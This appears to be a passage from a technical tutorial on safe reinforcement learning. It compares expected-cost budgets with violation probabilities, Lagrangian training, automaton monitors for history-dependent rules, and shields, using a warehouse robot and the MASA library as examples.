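MASA also converts costs back into yes-or-no verdicts. Under the documented convention, its probabilistic components treat a cost above 0.5 as a violation, so a collision counts and a step near an obstacle doesn't. MASA's source code uses "0.5 or more", so it also counts a step with a cost of exactly 0.5.

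Rescaling the costs can change which steps count as violations under this threshold. If the designer divides every cost and the budget by 100, the same policies satisfy the budget, but a collision now has a cost of about 0.1 and MASA no longer counts it as a violation. Adding costs can cause the opposite problem. If two warnings have a cost of 0.3 each, a step with both has a cost of 0.6 and counts as a violation, even though neither warning would count alone. A designer who trains with graded costs can avoid both problems by using a separate binary cost function to count violations.

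### What an average budget permits

Two policies for the robot can have the same expected cost but different probabilities of a violation. Policy A enters a spill in one episode out of ten and stays there for ten steps. Policy B enters a spill in every episode but leaves after one step. Under c_spill, the expected cost is 0.1 × 10 = 1 for policy A and 1 × 1 = 1 for policy B, so a budget of 1 permits both. The probability of a violation in an episode is 0.1 for A and 1 for B.

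Which policy is worse depends on the harm. If the danger is water seeping into the motor, ten steps in a puddle may be much worse than one. If the danger is skidding on entry, policy B is ten times as bad.

*SteinGate* (2026) objects that a policy can meet an expected-cost budget by balancing rare catastrophic failures against many safe runs, as policy A does. Chen and Paternain pointed out in 2024 that such a cumulative constraint can also allow violations in every trajectory, as with policy B.

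Sometimes the best policy under an expected-cost budget includes a deliberate risk of exceeding the budget. *ProSh* (2025), which presents a shielding method for expected-cost constraints, gives a small example with a budget of 0.5. The best policy within the budget chooses between two actions with equal probability and has an expected cost of exactly 0.5. One of its possible paths costs more than 0.5, so a method that kept every path within the budget would miss this policy. A similar policy in the warehouse would toss a coin before each trip to decide whether to drive through the puddle.

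Training logs can obscure the difference between average cost and the cost of a single episode. The monitor in MASA's *Constrained Markov Decision Process (CMDP)* marks an episode as satisfied if that episode's total cost is within the budget. With a budget of 1, it marks 90% of policy A's episodes as satisfied and all of policy B's, although both policies have the same expected cost. The default budget is 20, which under c_spill allows 20 steps in a spill per episode, so the log may falsely reassure a designer who forgets to set the budget.

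The expected cost can also only be estimated. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that measuring it exactly would require infinitely many trajectories, so its experiments average over a finite number of evaluation runs. This average can easily miss rare violations. A test of 20 episodes has a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of recording no spills for policy A, and would then estimate its cost as 0.

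### From expected cost to violation probability

An expected-cost budget can still guarantee a low probability of violation if it is small enough. Let N be the number of violating steps in an episode, and let V be 1 if N is at least 1, and 0 otherwise. In every episode V ≤ N, because an episode without violations gives 0 for both, and any other episode gives V = 1 and N ≥ 1. Averaging over episodes gives

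P(at least one violation) = E[V] ≤ E[N]

The probability of a violation is at most the expected total of a binary cost. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) use this bound in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* to turn a limit on the probability of a violation into a cost budget. To keep that probability at or below 5%, a designer can set the budget to 0.05.

The bound can be much stricter than necessary. The expected cost equals the probability of a violation times the average number of violating steps in episodes with at least one. For policy A, that average is ten, so it could meet a budget of 0.05 only by entering spills in at most one episode in 200, although the designer would have accepted one in 20.

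If graded costs are never negative, the probability of a violation is at most the expected total cost divided by the smallest cost of a violation. For example, if a collision costs at least 10, the probability of a collision is at most E[total cost]/10. With MASA's default budget of 20, this bound is 2, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

The gap disappears if the cost function assigns a cost only to the first violation in each episode. The expected cost is then E[V], the probability of a violation, which is 0.1 for policy A and 1 for policy B. This requires one bit of memory to record whether a violation has already happened, because the current label alone no longer determines the cost. Another option is to end the episode at the first violation, but if the robot loses a point at every step until it delivers, driving into a spill becomes a quick way to stop losing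 points.

Applying the cost only once also gives the agent less to learn from. When Mestres and colleagues constrained the probability of a violation directly, learning tended to stall, possibly because the signal was sparse. They switched to a cost for each unsafe step and smoothed it, so that safe states close to danger have a higher cost than safe states far from it. Their smoothing uses a continuous measure of the distance to danger, which a label does not contain. A label-based design can approximate the smoothing by assigning small costs to a few warning propositions.

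### Late violations and discounting

Discounting reduces the cost of late violations. Suppose the cost discount factor γ_c is 0.99 and a policy always drives into a spill for one step, at step 200. The discounted cost is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.13, so the policy meets a budget of 0.2 even though it breaks the rule in every episode. Any single one-step violation from step 161 onward would also fall within this budget.

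The inequality E[V] ≤ E[N] therefore needs a correction. If the last step of the episode is step T, the smallest weight on any step is γ_c^T, and so

P(at least one violation) ≤ E[discounted cost] / γ_c^T

In the example, a budget of 0.2 gives an upper limit of about 1.5 on the violation probability, which rules nothing out because a probability can't exceed 1. To guarantee a violation probability of at most δ, the discounted budget has to be δ·γ_c^T. For δ = 0.2 and T = 200, that is about 0.027.

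Such a small budget permits very few early violations. A policy that enters a spill at step 0 in one episode out of ten has a discounted cost of 0.1 and fails the test, even though its violation probability is half the permitted 20%. Mestres and colleagues derive this correction but still train with γ_c below 1, because that worked better with the smoothed cost in their experiments.

Designers can also use a higher discount factor for costs than for rewards, which *ProSh* describes as common in practice. However, when the two factors differ, an optimal policy may have to depend on what happened earlier in the episode as well as on the current state.

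### Different constraints on the same label

Expected cost is only one of the limits a designer can place on `spill`. MASA's *Constraints Tour* runs the same actions in the same environment under each of the library's constraints, and the same labels yield different safety metrics. The table gives a similar comparison for policies A and B, assuming every episode has 100 steps.

| Constraint on `spill` | Policy A | Policy B |
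|---|---|---|
| Expected cost: at most 1 per episode on average | met | met |
| Share of unsafe steps: at most 1% in each episode | broken in 1 episode out of 10 | met in every episode |
| Probability: a violation in at most 20% of episodes | met | broken |
| Per-step cost: at most 0.5 at every step | broken in 1 episode out of 10 | broken in every episode |
| Zero violation: no step in a spill, ever | broken in 1 episode out of 10 | broken in every episode |

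The last two constraints are equivalent for a binary cost but not for a graded one. In the collision example, a step near an obstacle costs 0.1. Any number of these steps would satisfy a per-step limit of 0.5, but a single one would exceed a total budget of 0.

The names of constraints in software can be misleading. The `ProbabilisticSafety` constraint in MASA limits the share of unsafe steps within one episode, as in the second row of the table, and does not estimate the probability of a violation. MASA's `PCTL` monitor is named after Probabilistic Computation Tree Logic, a language for rules about probabilities, but it only records whether an unsafe step has occurred so far and never uses the probability threshold it stores. To estimate the probability of a violation, the designer has to average this monitor's results over many episodes.

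A designer can also set a separate probability limit for each rule:

P(`G ¬spill`) ≥ 0.95 and P(`G ¬(fast ∧ human_near)`) ≥ 0.999

The robot may enter a spill in up to 5% of episodes but may speed near a person in at most 0.1%. Entering spills less often doesn't allow it to speed near people more often, so the designer doesn't have to decide how many spill entries are as bad as one instance of speeding near a person.

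Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2026), in *SC2*, call this type of limit multi-objective avoidance, and study rules in which one probability limit contains another. Their experiments use the rule

P≥q ( `G` P≥0.6 ( `G ¬unsafe` ) )

The inner part is true in a state if an agent starting there has at least a 60% chance of avoiding unsafe states forever. The outer part requires that, with probability at least q, the agent never enters a state where the inner part is false. A human operator might need to take over in such a state. For example, if the robot turns into an aisle where it has a 50% chance of ending up in a spill, the inner part becomes false at the turn, before any spill label appears.

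No function of the current label can express this rule, because the inner condition depends on the probabilities of later events. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues calculate these probabilities from a model of the environment, and block choices that would break the rule instead of assigning them a cost.

The experiments used four MASA environments, with q set to 0.5 and 0.9. Two were Pac-Man games, and the larger of these had more than 100,000 states even with the coins removed from the safety model. The third was a 15 × 15 grid with bombs. In the fourth, the agent fills a media-streaming buffer and must not use the fast setting for more than half of the episode's steps. The experiments used five random seeds for the larger Pac-Man game and three for each of the other environments.

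The published results are reward curves. The evidence for safety is a proof that the rule holds throughout training, which assumes the model is correct. The experiments include no comparison with a method based on expected cost, so they do not show how much reward the agent gives up for the stronger guarantee.

### Training with a Lagrange multiplier

To train an agent under an expected-cost budget B, designers often turn the constraint into a price. The price is a number λ ≥ 0, called a Lagrange multiplier, and the agent maximises

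E[total reward] − λ · (E[total cost] − B)

Training alternates between two updates. In the first, any reinforcement learning algorithm improves the policy while λ stays fixed. In the second, the program measures the cost of the current policy and adjusts the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (measured cost − B))

The learning rate η controls how fast λ changes. If the policy is over budget, λ rises and unsafe behaviour is penalised more heavily. If it is under budget, λ falls, but never below 0.

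Suppose the robot earns 10 points for a delivery through a puddle, which has a constraint cost of 1, and 8.5 points for a delivery by a dry route, which has a constraint cost of 0. The budget is 0.2, η is 1 and λ starts at 0. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the agent always takes the route that is better at the current value of λ.

| Price λ | Puddle route, 10 − λ | Dry route | Agent's choice | Next λ |
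|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8.5 | puddle | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 9.2 | 8.5 | puddle | 1.6 |
| 1.6 | 8.4 | 8.5 | dry | 1.4 |
| 1.4 | 8.6 | 8.5 | puddle | 2.2 |
| 2.2 | 7.8 | 8.5 | dry | 2.0 |

After this, the agent keeps to the dry route until λ falls to 1.4 again, and the cycle repeats with one round on the puddle route for every four on the dry route. The average cost over a cycle is 0.2, exactly the budget, but the agent never has a policy whose own average cost is 0.2. If training stops at the wrong moment, the final policy drives through the puddle on every trip. The best policy within the budget takes the puddle route on 20% of trips and earns 8.8 points on average. An agent could settle on such a mixture at λ = 1.5, where the two routes are equally good.

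Real policies change more gradually, but Goodall and colleagues describe the same tendency to move back and forth across the limit, often with many violations during training. They also warn that the method converges slowly and is very sensitive to the initial value and learning rate of λ, so each new environment needs a lot of tuning. The method is attractive mainly because it is simple and works with almost any learning algorithm.

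Among the alternatives, linear programming gives exact solutions but becomes impractical between 10,000 and 100,000 states. Primal methods don't use λ. When the policy is at risk of exceeding the budget, they adjust it using the gradient of the expected cost. According to Goodall and colleagues, these methods satisfy constraints more reliably but take more computation and are often harder to implement.

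The multiplier λ sets the weight of cost relative to reward, but it doesn't change the relative weights of events within a graded cost. At any λ, the penalty for a collision remains 100 times the penalty for a step near an obstacle. If the designer gives collisions a separate cost function and budget, collisions also get a separate multiplier, which can rise independently.

### Comparing the methods on a humanoid robot

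Mestres and colleagues compared several of these approaches by training a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, to squat while keeping the base of its body at least 0.4 m above the ground. A single proposition, such as `too_low`, could express this invariant. The policy chose an action 50 times per second in ten-second episodes, so it could break the rule at any of about 500 steps per episode.

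The baseline was proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, without any safety constraint. The other methods were PPO with a Lagrange multiplier, PPO with a fixed penalty for unsafe behaviour at several weights, constrained policy optimization (CPO), which is a primal method, and the proposed method, RSGF-RL. At each update, RSGF-RL looks for the policy change closest to the one that would most improve the reward, while limiting how far the expected cost can rise. It has no multiplier or penalty weight, but it does have other settings.

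The researchers ran five random seeds and measured reward and the fraction of episodes with at least one violation. The methods trained on accumulated costs, while the safety measure was the probability of a violation. RSGF-RL did better than CPO on both measures, and it had fewer violations than PPO with a Lagrange multiplier at a very similar reward. A fixed penalty did about as well as RSGF-RL when its weight was right, but the right weight depended heavily on the task, and the researchers saw no clear way to choose it in advance.

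In a second experiment, a small drone was trained to fly to changing targets among obstacles, some of which moved toward it. PPO with safety penalties sacrificed safety for a higher return, and increasing the penalties made training unstable. RSGF-RL achieved a comparable task return with a low violation rate throughout training, and its settings needed little tuning.

These results support the complaints about tuning, but the comparison with CPO and the Lagrangian method covers only the squatting task, and the paper presents its results as training curves without a table of violation rates. A different schedule for λ might also have narrowed the gap.

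The theory behind RSGF-RL doesn't fully cover the experiments either. It bounds the constraint violation during training with high probability, provided the agent runs enough episodes before each update. For a policy with 100,000 parameters, an estimation error of 0.05 and a 1% chance of failure per update, the formula requires about 1.4 billion episodes per update if all its other constants are 1. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't meet this condition and that the policies were safer in practice than the theory guarantees.

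## Rules that depend on history

Of the robot's three rules, only the washing rule, `G (spill → (¬clean_room W wash))`, depends on history. Compare the label traces of two short trips:

- {`spill`}, {`wash`}, {`clean_room`}
- {`spill`}, ∅, {`clean_room`}

Suppose a robot must not enter a clean room with dirty wheels. On one trip it washes its wheels before entering, and on another it carries dirty water in. Both trips end with the label {`clean_room`}, so a cost that depends only on the current label must be the same for both final steps. A cost of 0 leaves the violation on the second trip unpenalized, while a cost of 1 also penalizes the robot for entering with clean wheels.

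Changing the costs of the other labels does not help. Suppose the designer gives {`wash`} a cost of −1 to cancel the cost of entering the clean room afterwards. A robot that washes, enters a spill and then enters the clean room breaks the rule, but its trace contains the same three labels as the first trip in a different order, so the undiscounted total cost is the same.

### A monitor with three states

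The missing information is whether the robot has been in a spill since it last washed. A *monitor* reads the labels one by one and remembers this. It starts in the state "clean" and follows this table:

| Current monitor state | Label has `spill` | Label has `wash` | Label has `clean_room` | Any other label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clean | contaminated | clean | clean | clean |
| contaminated | contaminated | clean | violated | contaminated |
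| violated | violated | violated | violated | violated |

The two trips now lead to different monitor states:

| Step | First trip | Monitor | Second trip | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | {`spill`} | contaminated | {`spill`} | contaminated |
| 1 | {`wash`} | clean | ∅ | contaminated |
| 2 | {`clean_room`} | clean | {`clean_room`} | violated |

This monitor is a *deterministic finite automaton* (DFA), which consists of a finite set of states Q, an alphabet Σ of possible inputs, a transition function δ : Q × Σ → Q, an initial state q₀ and a set F ⊆ Q of accepting states. Here the alphabet is 2^AP, so each input is one label. A DFA accepts a sequence of inputs if the sequence leaves it in an accepting state. The word "accepting" is misleading here because the DFA accepts bad prefixes, so F contains only the state "violated".

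The simplest cost for step t is 1 if the monitor is in F after reading the label, and 0 otherwise. The cost depends on the monitor state, which summarises the whole trace so far.

*RECREG* (2026), a paper on shields for such rules, calls a safety property *regular* if a DFA can recognise its bad prefixes. Every safety property written in LTL is regular, so each one has a monitor.

In MASA, the washing monitor takes a few lines:

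```python
CLEAN, CONTAMINATED, VIOLATED = 0, 1, 2
dfa = DFA([CLEAN, CONTAMINATED, VIOLATED], CLEAN, [VIOLATED])
dfa.add_edge(CLEAN, CONTAMINATED, Atom("spill"))
dfa.add_edge(CONTAMINATED, CLEAN, Atom("wash"))
dfa.add_edge(CONTAMINATED, VIOLATED, Atom("clean_room"))
```

If no edge matches the label, the monitor stays in its current state. MASA's *Propositional Formula* explains that the library has no operators such as `G` or `U`, so the designer has to build the automaton by hand or with another tool.

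If two edges match, MASA takes the one that the designer added first. This would matter if a label could contain both `wash` and `clean_room`. The LTL formula and the code above both allow such a step, but swapping the last two lines of the code would make it a violation. Changing the condition on the last edge to `clean_room ∧ ¬wash` removes the dependence on order.

Different rules can use the same labels. MASA's *LTL Safety Colour Bomb* uses a gridworld where some cells have the label `bomb`. One monitor reports a violation as soon as the agent enters a bomb cell. Another reports a violation only if the agent leaves a bomb cell without first staying there for one extra step. An agent that enters, waits one step and leaves violates only the first rule.

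Memory also makes the effects of a labelling mistake last longer. After one false `wash` label, the monitor treats a contaminated robot as clean until the next spill.

### The product with the environment

To plan or learn under the washing rule, the designer combines the environment and the monitor into one decision problem, called the *product*. Each product state is a pair (s, q), where s is the environment state and q is the monitor state. If the warehouse floor has 100 cells and nothing else about the environment matters for this rule, the three monitor states give a product with 100 × 3 = 300 states.

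When the robot takes action a, the environment moves from s to s′ as usual, and the monitor reads the new label. In the definition by Goodall and colleagues, the new monitor state is

q′ = δ(q, L(s′))

The product moves to (s′, q′) with the same probability that the environment moves to s′, and the probability of reaching s′ with any other monitor state is zero.

The product starts in (s₀, δ(q₀, L(s₀))), so a robot that starts in a puddle is contaminated from the beginning.

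Some of the 300 pairs can never occur. For example, the monitor state cannot be "clean" while the robot is in a spill, because reading `spill` changes the state to "contaminated". A floor with 5 spill cells, 2 washing cells and 10 clean-room cells rules out 17 pairs, one per cell, leaving at most 283.

In the product, a rule about history becomes a rule about which states to avoid:

P(the trace satisfies the rule) = 1 − P(the product ever reaches a violated state)

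Katoen's *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems* uses the same reduction for Markov chains, and an MDP becomes a Markov chain once the policy is fixed. Standard algorithms can then compute the probability of a breach from every product state, which the monitor alone does not provide. For example, if a contaminated robot is in a one-way corridor that leads into the clean room, the monitor's state is still "contaminated", but the computed probability of a breach is already 1.

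Goodall and colleagues work through an example with the rule `G (a → X b)`, which requires b at the step after every a. The first state is labelled {a, b}. Its only action leads to a state labelled {b} with probability 0.7 and to one labelled {a} with probability 0.3. The monitor has already read the a in the first label, so the rule requires b in the next one, and the second outcome breaks the rule. No policy can therefore satisfy the rule with probability above 0.7.

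Each additional monitor multiplies the size of the product. Ten rules with three monitor states each could produce 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations for every cell. Sometimes the designer can avoid this by combining rules in one automaton. The speed rule, for example, needs no new states, only edges to "violated" for labels that contain both `fast` and `human_near`. But the designer could then no longer tell from the log which of the two rules the robot broke.

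### Why the agent must see the monitor state

Suppose the robot reaches a junction where the direct route to the delivery point goes through the clean room, and a longer route goes past the washing station. A robot with clean wheels should take the direct route, and a contaminated one should wash first. If the agent observes only its cell, the two situations look identical, so an ordinary policy must treat them the same.

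Suppose the direct route earns 10 points, the detour earns 7, and the robot arrives contaminated on 20% of trips. An agent that must never break the rule and sees only its cell has to take the detour every time, so it earns 7 points. If it also sees the monitor state, it takes the detour only when contaminated and earns 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 7 = 9.4 points on average.

The agent that sees the monitor state still averages more points when some risk is allowed. If the probability of a breach can be at most 5%, the agent that sees only its cell can take the direct route on a quarter of its trips, which raises its average to 7.75 points. The agent that sees the monitor state can take the direct route on a quarter of its contaminated trips, and averages 9.55 points.

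A policy with its own memory, such as a recurrent neural network, could learn to remember the puddle, but it would have to learn from experience which past events matter. The monitor already provides this information.

Goodall and colleagues state that, in any finite environment, at least one policy that maximises the probability of satisfying the rule is memoryless on the product, so it chooses actions from the current pair (s, q) alone. If the aim is instead to maximise reward within a 5% risk limit, the choice of action may also depend on how much of that 5% remains. MASA's *Probabilistic Shielding* adds this remaining risk to the state.

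MASA's wrapper for LTL rules automatically adds the monitor state to the agent's observation. It can combine the cell and the monitor state into one number, append the monitor state to a vector of sensor readings, or return the original observation and the monitor state separately. In the first format, cell 42 with a contaminated robot becomes observation 142 (1 × 100 + 42).

### Charging once or at every step

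Once the washing monitor reaches "violated", it stays there for the rest of the episode. The designer has to decide whether the agent incurs a cost of 1 only once, for the breach, or at every step from then on.

MASA's *Linear Temporal Logic (LTL)* describes a cost of 1 when the automaton "transitions into" a violation state, which suggests that the cost applies only once. But the MASA source code returns 1 after every step that ends in such a state, even if the monitor was already there. In an episode of 100 steps numbered from 0 to 99, a breach at step 10 gives a total cost of 90, while a breach at step 90 gives 10. The log's `cum_unsafe` value is counted the same way, so 90 can mean one breach followed by 89 harmless steps.

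Adding a cost at every step from a breach onward gives the agent a reason to delay the breach. Under a budget of 1 per episode, the robot could enter the clean room with dirty wheels on the last step of every trip, but at step 10 on only one trip in 90. The agent also has a reason to finish quickly after a breach, whether or not that is safe. If the agent can't observe the monitor state, an ordinary aisle cell appears to have a cost of 0 on some trips and 1 on others.

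The designer can apply the cost once per episode by setting it to 1 only when the monitor moves into F from a state outside F. As before, the expected undiscounted cost equals the probability of a breach. A budget of zero means the same under both methods, because both give a positive cost to every episode with a breach.

Neither method distinguishes one second in the clean room with dirty wheels from a whole minute. If that matters, the designer can let the monitor leave "violated". The monitor then returns to "clean" when the robot washes, and to "contaminated" when the robot leaves the clean room without washing. Adding a constraint cost at every step in "violated" now counts the steps the robot spends contaminating the room.

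### Which label the monitor reads

The product definition above uses L(s′), the label of the state the robot has just reached. MASA's wrapper does the same during an episode. The library also has two functions that build a product in advance, but their documentation gives q′ = δ(q, L(s)), which uses the label of the state the robot is leaving.

The difference shows up when a contaminated robot makes two moves, from an aisle into the clean room and then out into another aisle.

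| After | Robot's location | Monitor reads the new label | Monitor reads the old label |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | first aisle | contaminated | contaminated |
| move 1 | clean room | violated | contaminated |
| move 2 | second aisle | violated | violated |

With the old label, the breach appears one step late. This doesn't change the probability of an eventual breach if the robot always makes another move. But if the trip ends in the clean room, the product never shows the breach.

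Mixing the two conventions can cause a worse error. Suppose a planner takes the current monitor state from the wrapper, which has already read the current label, and looks up the next state in a product that reads the same label again. The washing monitor is unaffected, because reading the same label twice in a row leaves it in the same state as reading it once. But the bomb monitor that requires one extra step counts the second reading of `bomb` as that step, so the planner treats leaving at once as allowed, although the rule forbids it.

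In the MASA source code, the function that builds a compact list of successor states uses the old label, as documented. According to its documentation, the function that builds a full transition matrix takes an input matrix whose first index is the current state and whose second is the next state. In a hand calculation with that indexing, two environment states and a two-state monitor, the outgoing probabilities sum to 0 for one product state and 2 for another. If the first index is the next state instead, the same code gives the correct product and uses the new label, with no delay. The one-step delay from using the old label is therefore clear only in the compact version.

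*MASA-Safe-RL* (Goodall, Adalat and colleagues, 2025) describes the library as being at a very early stage, so these functions may change. Designers can check their own version by running a short episode through both the wrapper and the product and comparing the monitor states at each step.

The initial label is also easy to overlook. In the `G (a → X b)` example, Goodall and colleagues define the monitor as having already read the initial label, {a, b}, at the start, but their final diagram shows it still in its initial state. If the monitor skipped that label, it would not require b at the next step, and the outcome with probability 0.3 would not yet count as a violation.

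### Early experiments with formal language constraints

In *Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Quint, Xu and colleagues (2019) tested this approach on several reinforcement learning benchmarks. They wrote safety rules as regular expressions, which are patterns over sequences of symbols, and converted them into DFAs. A translation function, like a labelling function, turns each transition into a symbol such as "left" or "right". The DFA reads the symbol, and a cost function assigns a number to the resulting DFA state. One rule forbids dithering (left, right, left, right or its mirror image), and another forbids moving in the same direction four times in a row.

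They gave the agent the DFA state as an extra input and also tried a denser cost, which adds this term to the cost of violations:

β(γΦ(qₜ) − Φ(qₜ₋₁))

where β sets the size of the addition, γ is the discount factor and Φ(q) is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when a violation is likely to come soon. They defined it as

Φ(q) = (1/2)^(expected steps until a violation / baseline)

The baseline is the episode length divided by the cost limit, so an episode of 1,000 steps with a limit of 25 has a baseline of 40 steps. The expected number of steps was estimated from past episodes.

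Suppose the warehouse robot usually breaks the washing rule about 40 steps after it becomes contaminated, but about 400 steps after its wheels were last clean. Then Φ is 0.5 for "contaminated" and about 0.001 for "clean". With β and γ both equal to 1, driving into a spill adds a cost of about 0.5, and washing subtracts the same amount. The agent therefore receives the cost signal at the spill instead of at the clean-room door, and its total cost is zero if it washes in time.

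For their main comparison, Quint and colleagues used 12 tasks from Safety Gym, a benchmark in which simulated robots reach goals, press buttons or push boxes among hazards. They trained PPO with a Lagrange multiplier, both with and without the DFA state as an input. The table shows five of the tasks. Each cell gives two results, first with the DFA state and then without it, as fractions of the result for PPO without constraints.

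| Task | Return | Violations at the end of training | Cost over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Goal1 | 0.750 / 0.918 | 0.427 / 0.925 | 0.281 / 0.503 |
| Point-Push1 | 0.549 / 0.692 | 0.042 / 0.496 | 0.061 / 0.543 |
| Point-Push2 | 0.938 / 0.670 | 0.173 / 0.295 | 0.148 / 0.258 |
| Car-Button2 | 0.031 / 0.009 | 0.147 / 0.009 | 0.076 / 0.078 |
| Car-Push2 | 0.256 / 0.025 | 0.086 / 0.115 | 0.124 / 0.202 |

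The DFA state reduced the cost over training in 11 of the 12 tasks and the violations at the end of training in nine. Quint and colleagues report that the agent with the DFA state was strictly better in six tasks, with a higher return and a lower cost. Their figures support this count if "cost" means the cost over all of training, but the count falls to four if it means violations at the end of training. In two of the six tasks, Car-Button1 and Car-Button2, both agents had barely learned the task, earning about 3% or less of the unconstrained return.

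These Safety Gym results are weak evidence about whether memory helps. The rule in all 12 tasks was to avoid touching hazards, which depends only on the current situation, and the DFA state was based on a rough measure of the distance to the nearest hazard. The improvement probably came from giving the agent this distance in a convenient form.

The Atari experiments tested rules that depend on history. One rule forbids moving in the same direction four times in a row. In Breakout, the baseline agent broke this rule 13.59 times per 100 steps. With a small penalty for violations and the DFA state as an input, the rate fell to 0.45, and the average score rose from 272 to 297. In Seaquest, the rate fell from 9.74 to 2.71, but the average score also fell, from 2,250 to 1,859. The baseline scores are identical for every rule in a game, which suggests that the baseline agent had no penalty. If so,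 the comparison does not separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of seeing the DFA state.

The dense cost had mixed results. It was part of the best setting for reducing violations in three of the eight combinations of game and rule. In Safety Gym, it increased the return at a given cost only when the penalties were small and both return and cost were high.

Quint and colleagues also used the DFA to block any action that would immediately cause a violation, which eliminated violations while the block was active. When they blocked actions only during training on Space Invaders, the agent did not learn to follow the repeated-movement rule without the block. It later broke the rule 14.62 times per 100 steps, compared with 10.88 for the baseline agent.

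Later work specifies and uses these automata differently. *Reinforcement Learning for Task Specifications with Action-Constraints* (2022) starts from an automaton of permitted action sequences and adds a violation state for any action the automaton doesn't permit, so the designer can describe what is allowed instead of listing every breach. Goodall and colleagues start from a temporal-logic formula and limit the probability of a violation instead of the expected total cost. *RECREG* uses the same kind of automaton in a shield, and reward machines use similar automata to assign rewards.

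### Rules that these monitors cannot express

Liveness properties have no bad prefix, so a monitor of this kind can't enforce a rule such as `G (spill → F wash)`, which requires the robot to wash at some point after every spill.

If every episode ends, the designer can require the robot to wash before the end of the trip. Spot's *ltlf2dfa*, a tool that translates LTL formulas over finite traces into DFAs, accepts such formulas. But acceptance by the resulting DFA is checked only at the end of the episode. If the designer used "not yet washed" as a violation state in MASA, the robot would incur a constraint cost at every step on its way to the washing station, even if it drove there directly.

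Another option is to set a deadline. "Wash within 20 steps of a spill" is a safety property, because the monitor can report a violation when the deadline passes. The monitor needs 22 states: one for when no wash is due, 20 for the countdown and one for a violation. The number of states grows with the deadline, so at 10 steps per second, a one-minute deadline needs 602 monitor states, and the product with 100 cells has 60,200 states.

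A finite monitor can count up to a fixed limit, such as three spill entries per trip, but it can't compare the number of washes with the number of spill entries if trips can be arbitrarily long. It also reads only one trace, so it can't check a rule about probabilities, such as one that requires at least a 60% chance of avoiding a spill.

Rules that cover several trips are difficult because MASA resets the monitor at the start of every episode. This is correct in a simulation that also resets the robot. In a real warehouse, a robot that ends one trip with dirty wheels starts the next with them, but after a reset the monitor would record the wheels as clean. The designer therefore has to carry the monitor state over from one trip to the next.

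## Shields that read labels

A monitor reports a breach after it has happened, while a *shield* blocks or replaces actions that could lead to one. Computing a cost requires only the label or monitor state of the step just taken, but a shield has to predict which labels could follow an action, sometimes many steps later. Its guarantee therefore depends on a model of the environment as well as on the labels.

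### Building a shield for a sloping floor

Alshiekh and colleagues compute a shield by solving a game between the agent and its environment. A floor with eight cells is enough to show how this works:

```
1   2   3   S
4   5   6   G
```

S is a spill and G is the delivery point. Traffic is one-way, so the robot can drive only east or south. It stays at G once it arrives. Cell 3 slopes toward the spill, so when the robot drives south from there, it usually reaches cell 6 but sometimes slides into S. The label is {`spill`} in S, {`goal`} in G and ∅ in the other six cells.

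The designer supplies two automata, a *specification automaton* and an *abstraction*. The specification automaton tracks the rule. For `G ¬spill` it has two states, "intact" and "broken", and the label {`spill`} moves it to "broken" permanently. The abstraction describes which labels can follow each action. After a move south from cell 3, for example, the next label can be ∅ or {`spill`}. The abstraction contains no probabilities and can be much simpler than the real environment, but it must include everything the environment can do.

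Six cells have the same label, so the current label doesn't show where the robot is. The abstraction tracks the robot's position using the starting cell and the actions taken since. The position is uncertain only after a move south from cell 3, and the next label resolves it.

The two automata together define the game. On each turn, the environment chooses any label the abstraction permits, and the agent responds with an action. The agent wins if the rule is never broken. Because the environment is treated as an opponent, a winning strategy must account for a slide, however rare it is.

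The *winning region* W is the set of positions from which the agent can avoid breaking the rule whatever the environment does. To find it, an algorithm starts with every position where the rule is unbroken and repeatedly removes those where every available action could lead outside the set, until nothing changes. Here, the first pass removes cell 3, because driving east leads into the spill and driving south might too. The second pass removes nothing, because the robot can still leave cell 2 by driving south.

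The shield then allows exactly those actions that are certain to lead to a position in W:

| Cell | Where each action can lead | Allowed actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | east: 2; south: 4 | east, south |
| 2 | east: 3; south: 5 | south |
| 3 | east: S; south: 6 or S | none |
| 4 | east: 5 | east |
| 5 | east: 6 | east |
| 6 | east: G | east |

In cell 2, the shield blocks a move that would produce the harmless label ∅. A cost function on labels would assign a cost of 0 to that move and to every other move until the robot was in the spill. The shield keeps the robot out of cell 3, so it never has to choose an action there.

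Alshiekh and colleagues prove that such a shield is minimally interfering. It blocks an action only if that action would create a risk of a breach in some environment consistent with the abstraction and with everything observed so far. A blocked action may still be safe in the real environment. If a cautious designer wrote an abstraction in which the robot could slide into S from any cell, the starting cell would fall outside W and no shield would exist.

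The same procedure works for a rule with memory, but the specification automaton is larger. For the hot-water tank and its valve rule, the game has 602 states, most of them winning. In one of them, the shield forbids closing the valve because the abstraction permits a sequence of water levels that ends in a breach, even though the level might stay where it is.

### Blocking actions or replacing them

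A *preemptive* shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions before each decision. A *post-posed* shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces the choice if it is unsafe. In cell 2, a preemptive shield offers only "south", while a post-posed shield replaces "east" with "south".

Preemptive shielding requires a learning algorithm that accepts a changing list of actions. Post-posed shielding also works with a fixed policy, and the agent needs no information about the shield. The agent can also submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one.

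When the shield replaces an action, the agent can still learn from the one it chose but did not execute. Alshiekh and colleagues consider either giving the agent a penalty for "east", which teaches it to avoid the action, or crediting "east" with the reward that "south" earned. With the shared reward, the final policy may well choose "east" in cell 2 on every trip, which is harmless only while the shield is active. Even with the penalty, nothing guarantees that the final policy avoids unsafe actions, so in both cases the shield has to stay on after training. Quint and colleagues, for example, removed the block on their Space Invaders agent's actions, and the agent then broke its rule more often than the baseline.

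A learning algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs also converges with a shield, because the environment and the shield together form a new MDP. This argument requires the agent to observe the shield's internal state, unless the environment state determines it. If a post-posed shield chooses replacement actions at random, their probabilities must also stay fixed over time.

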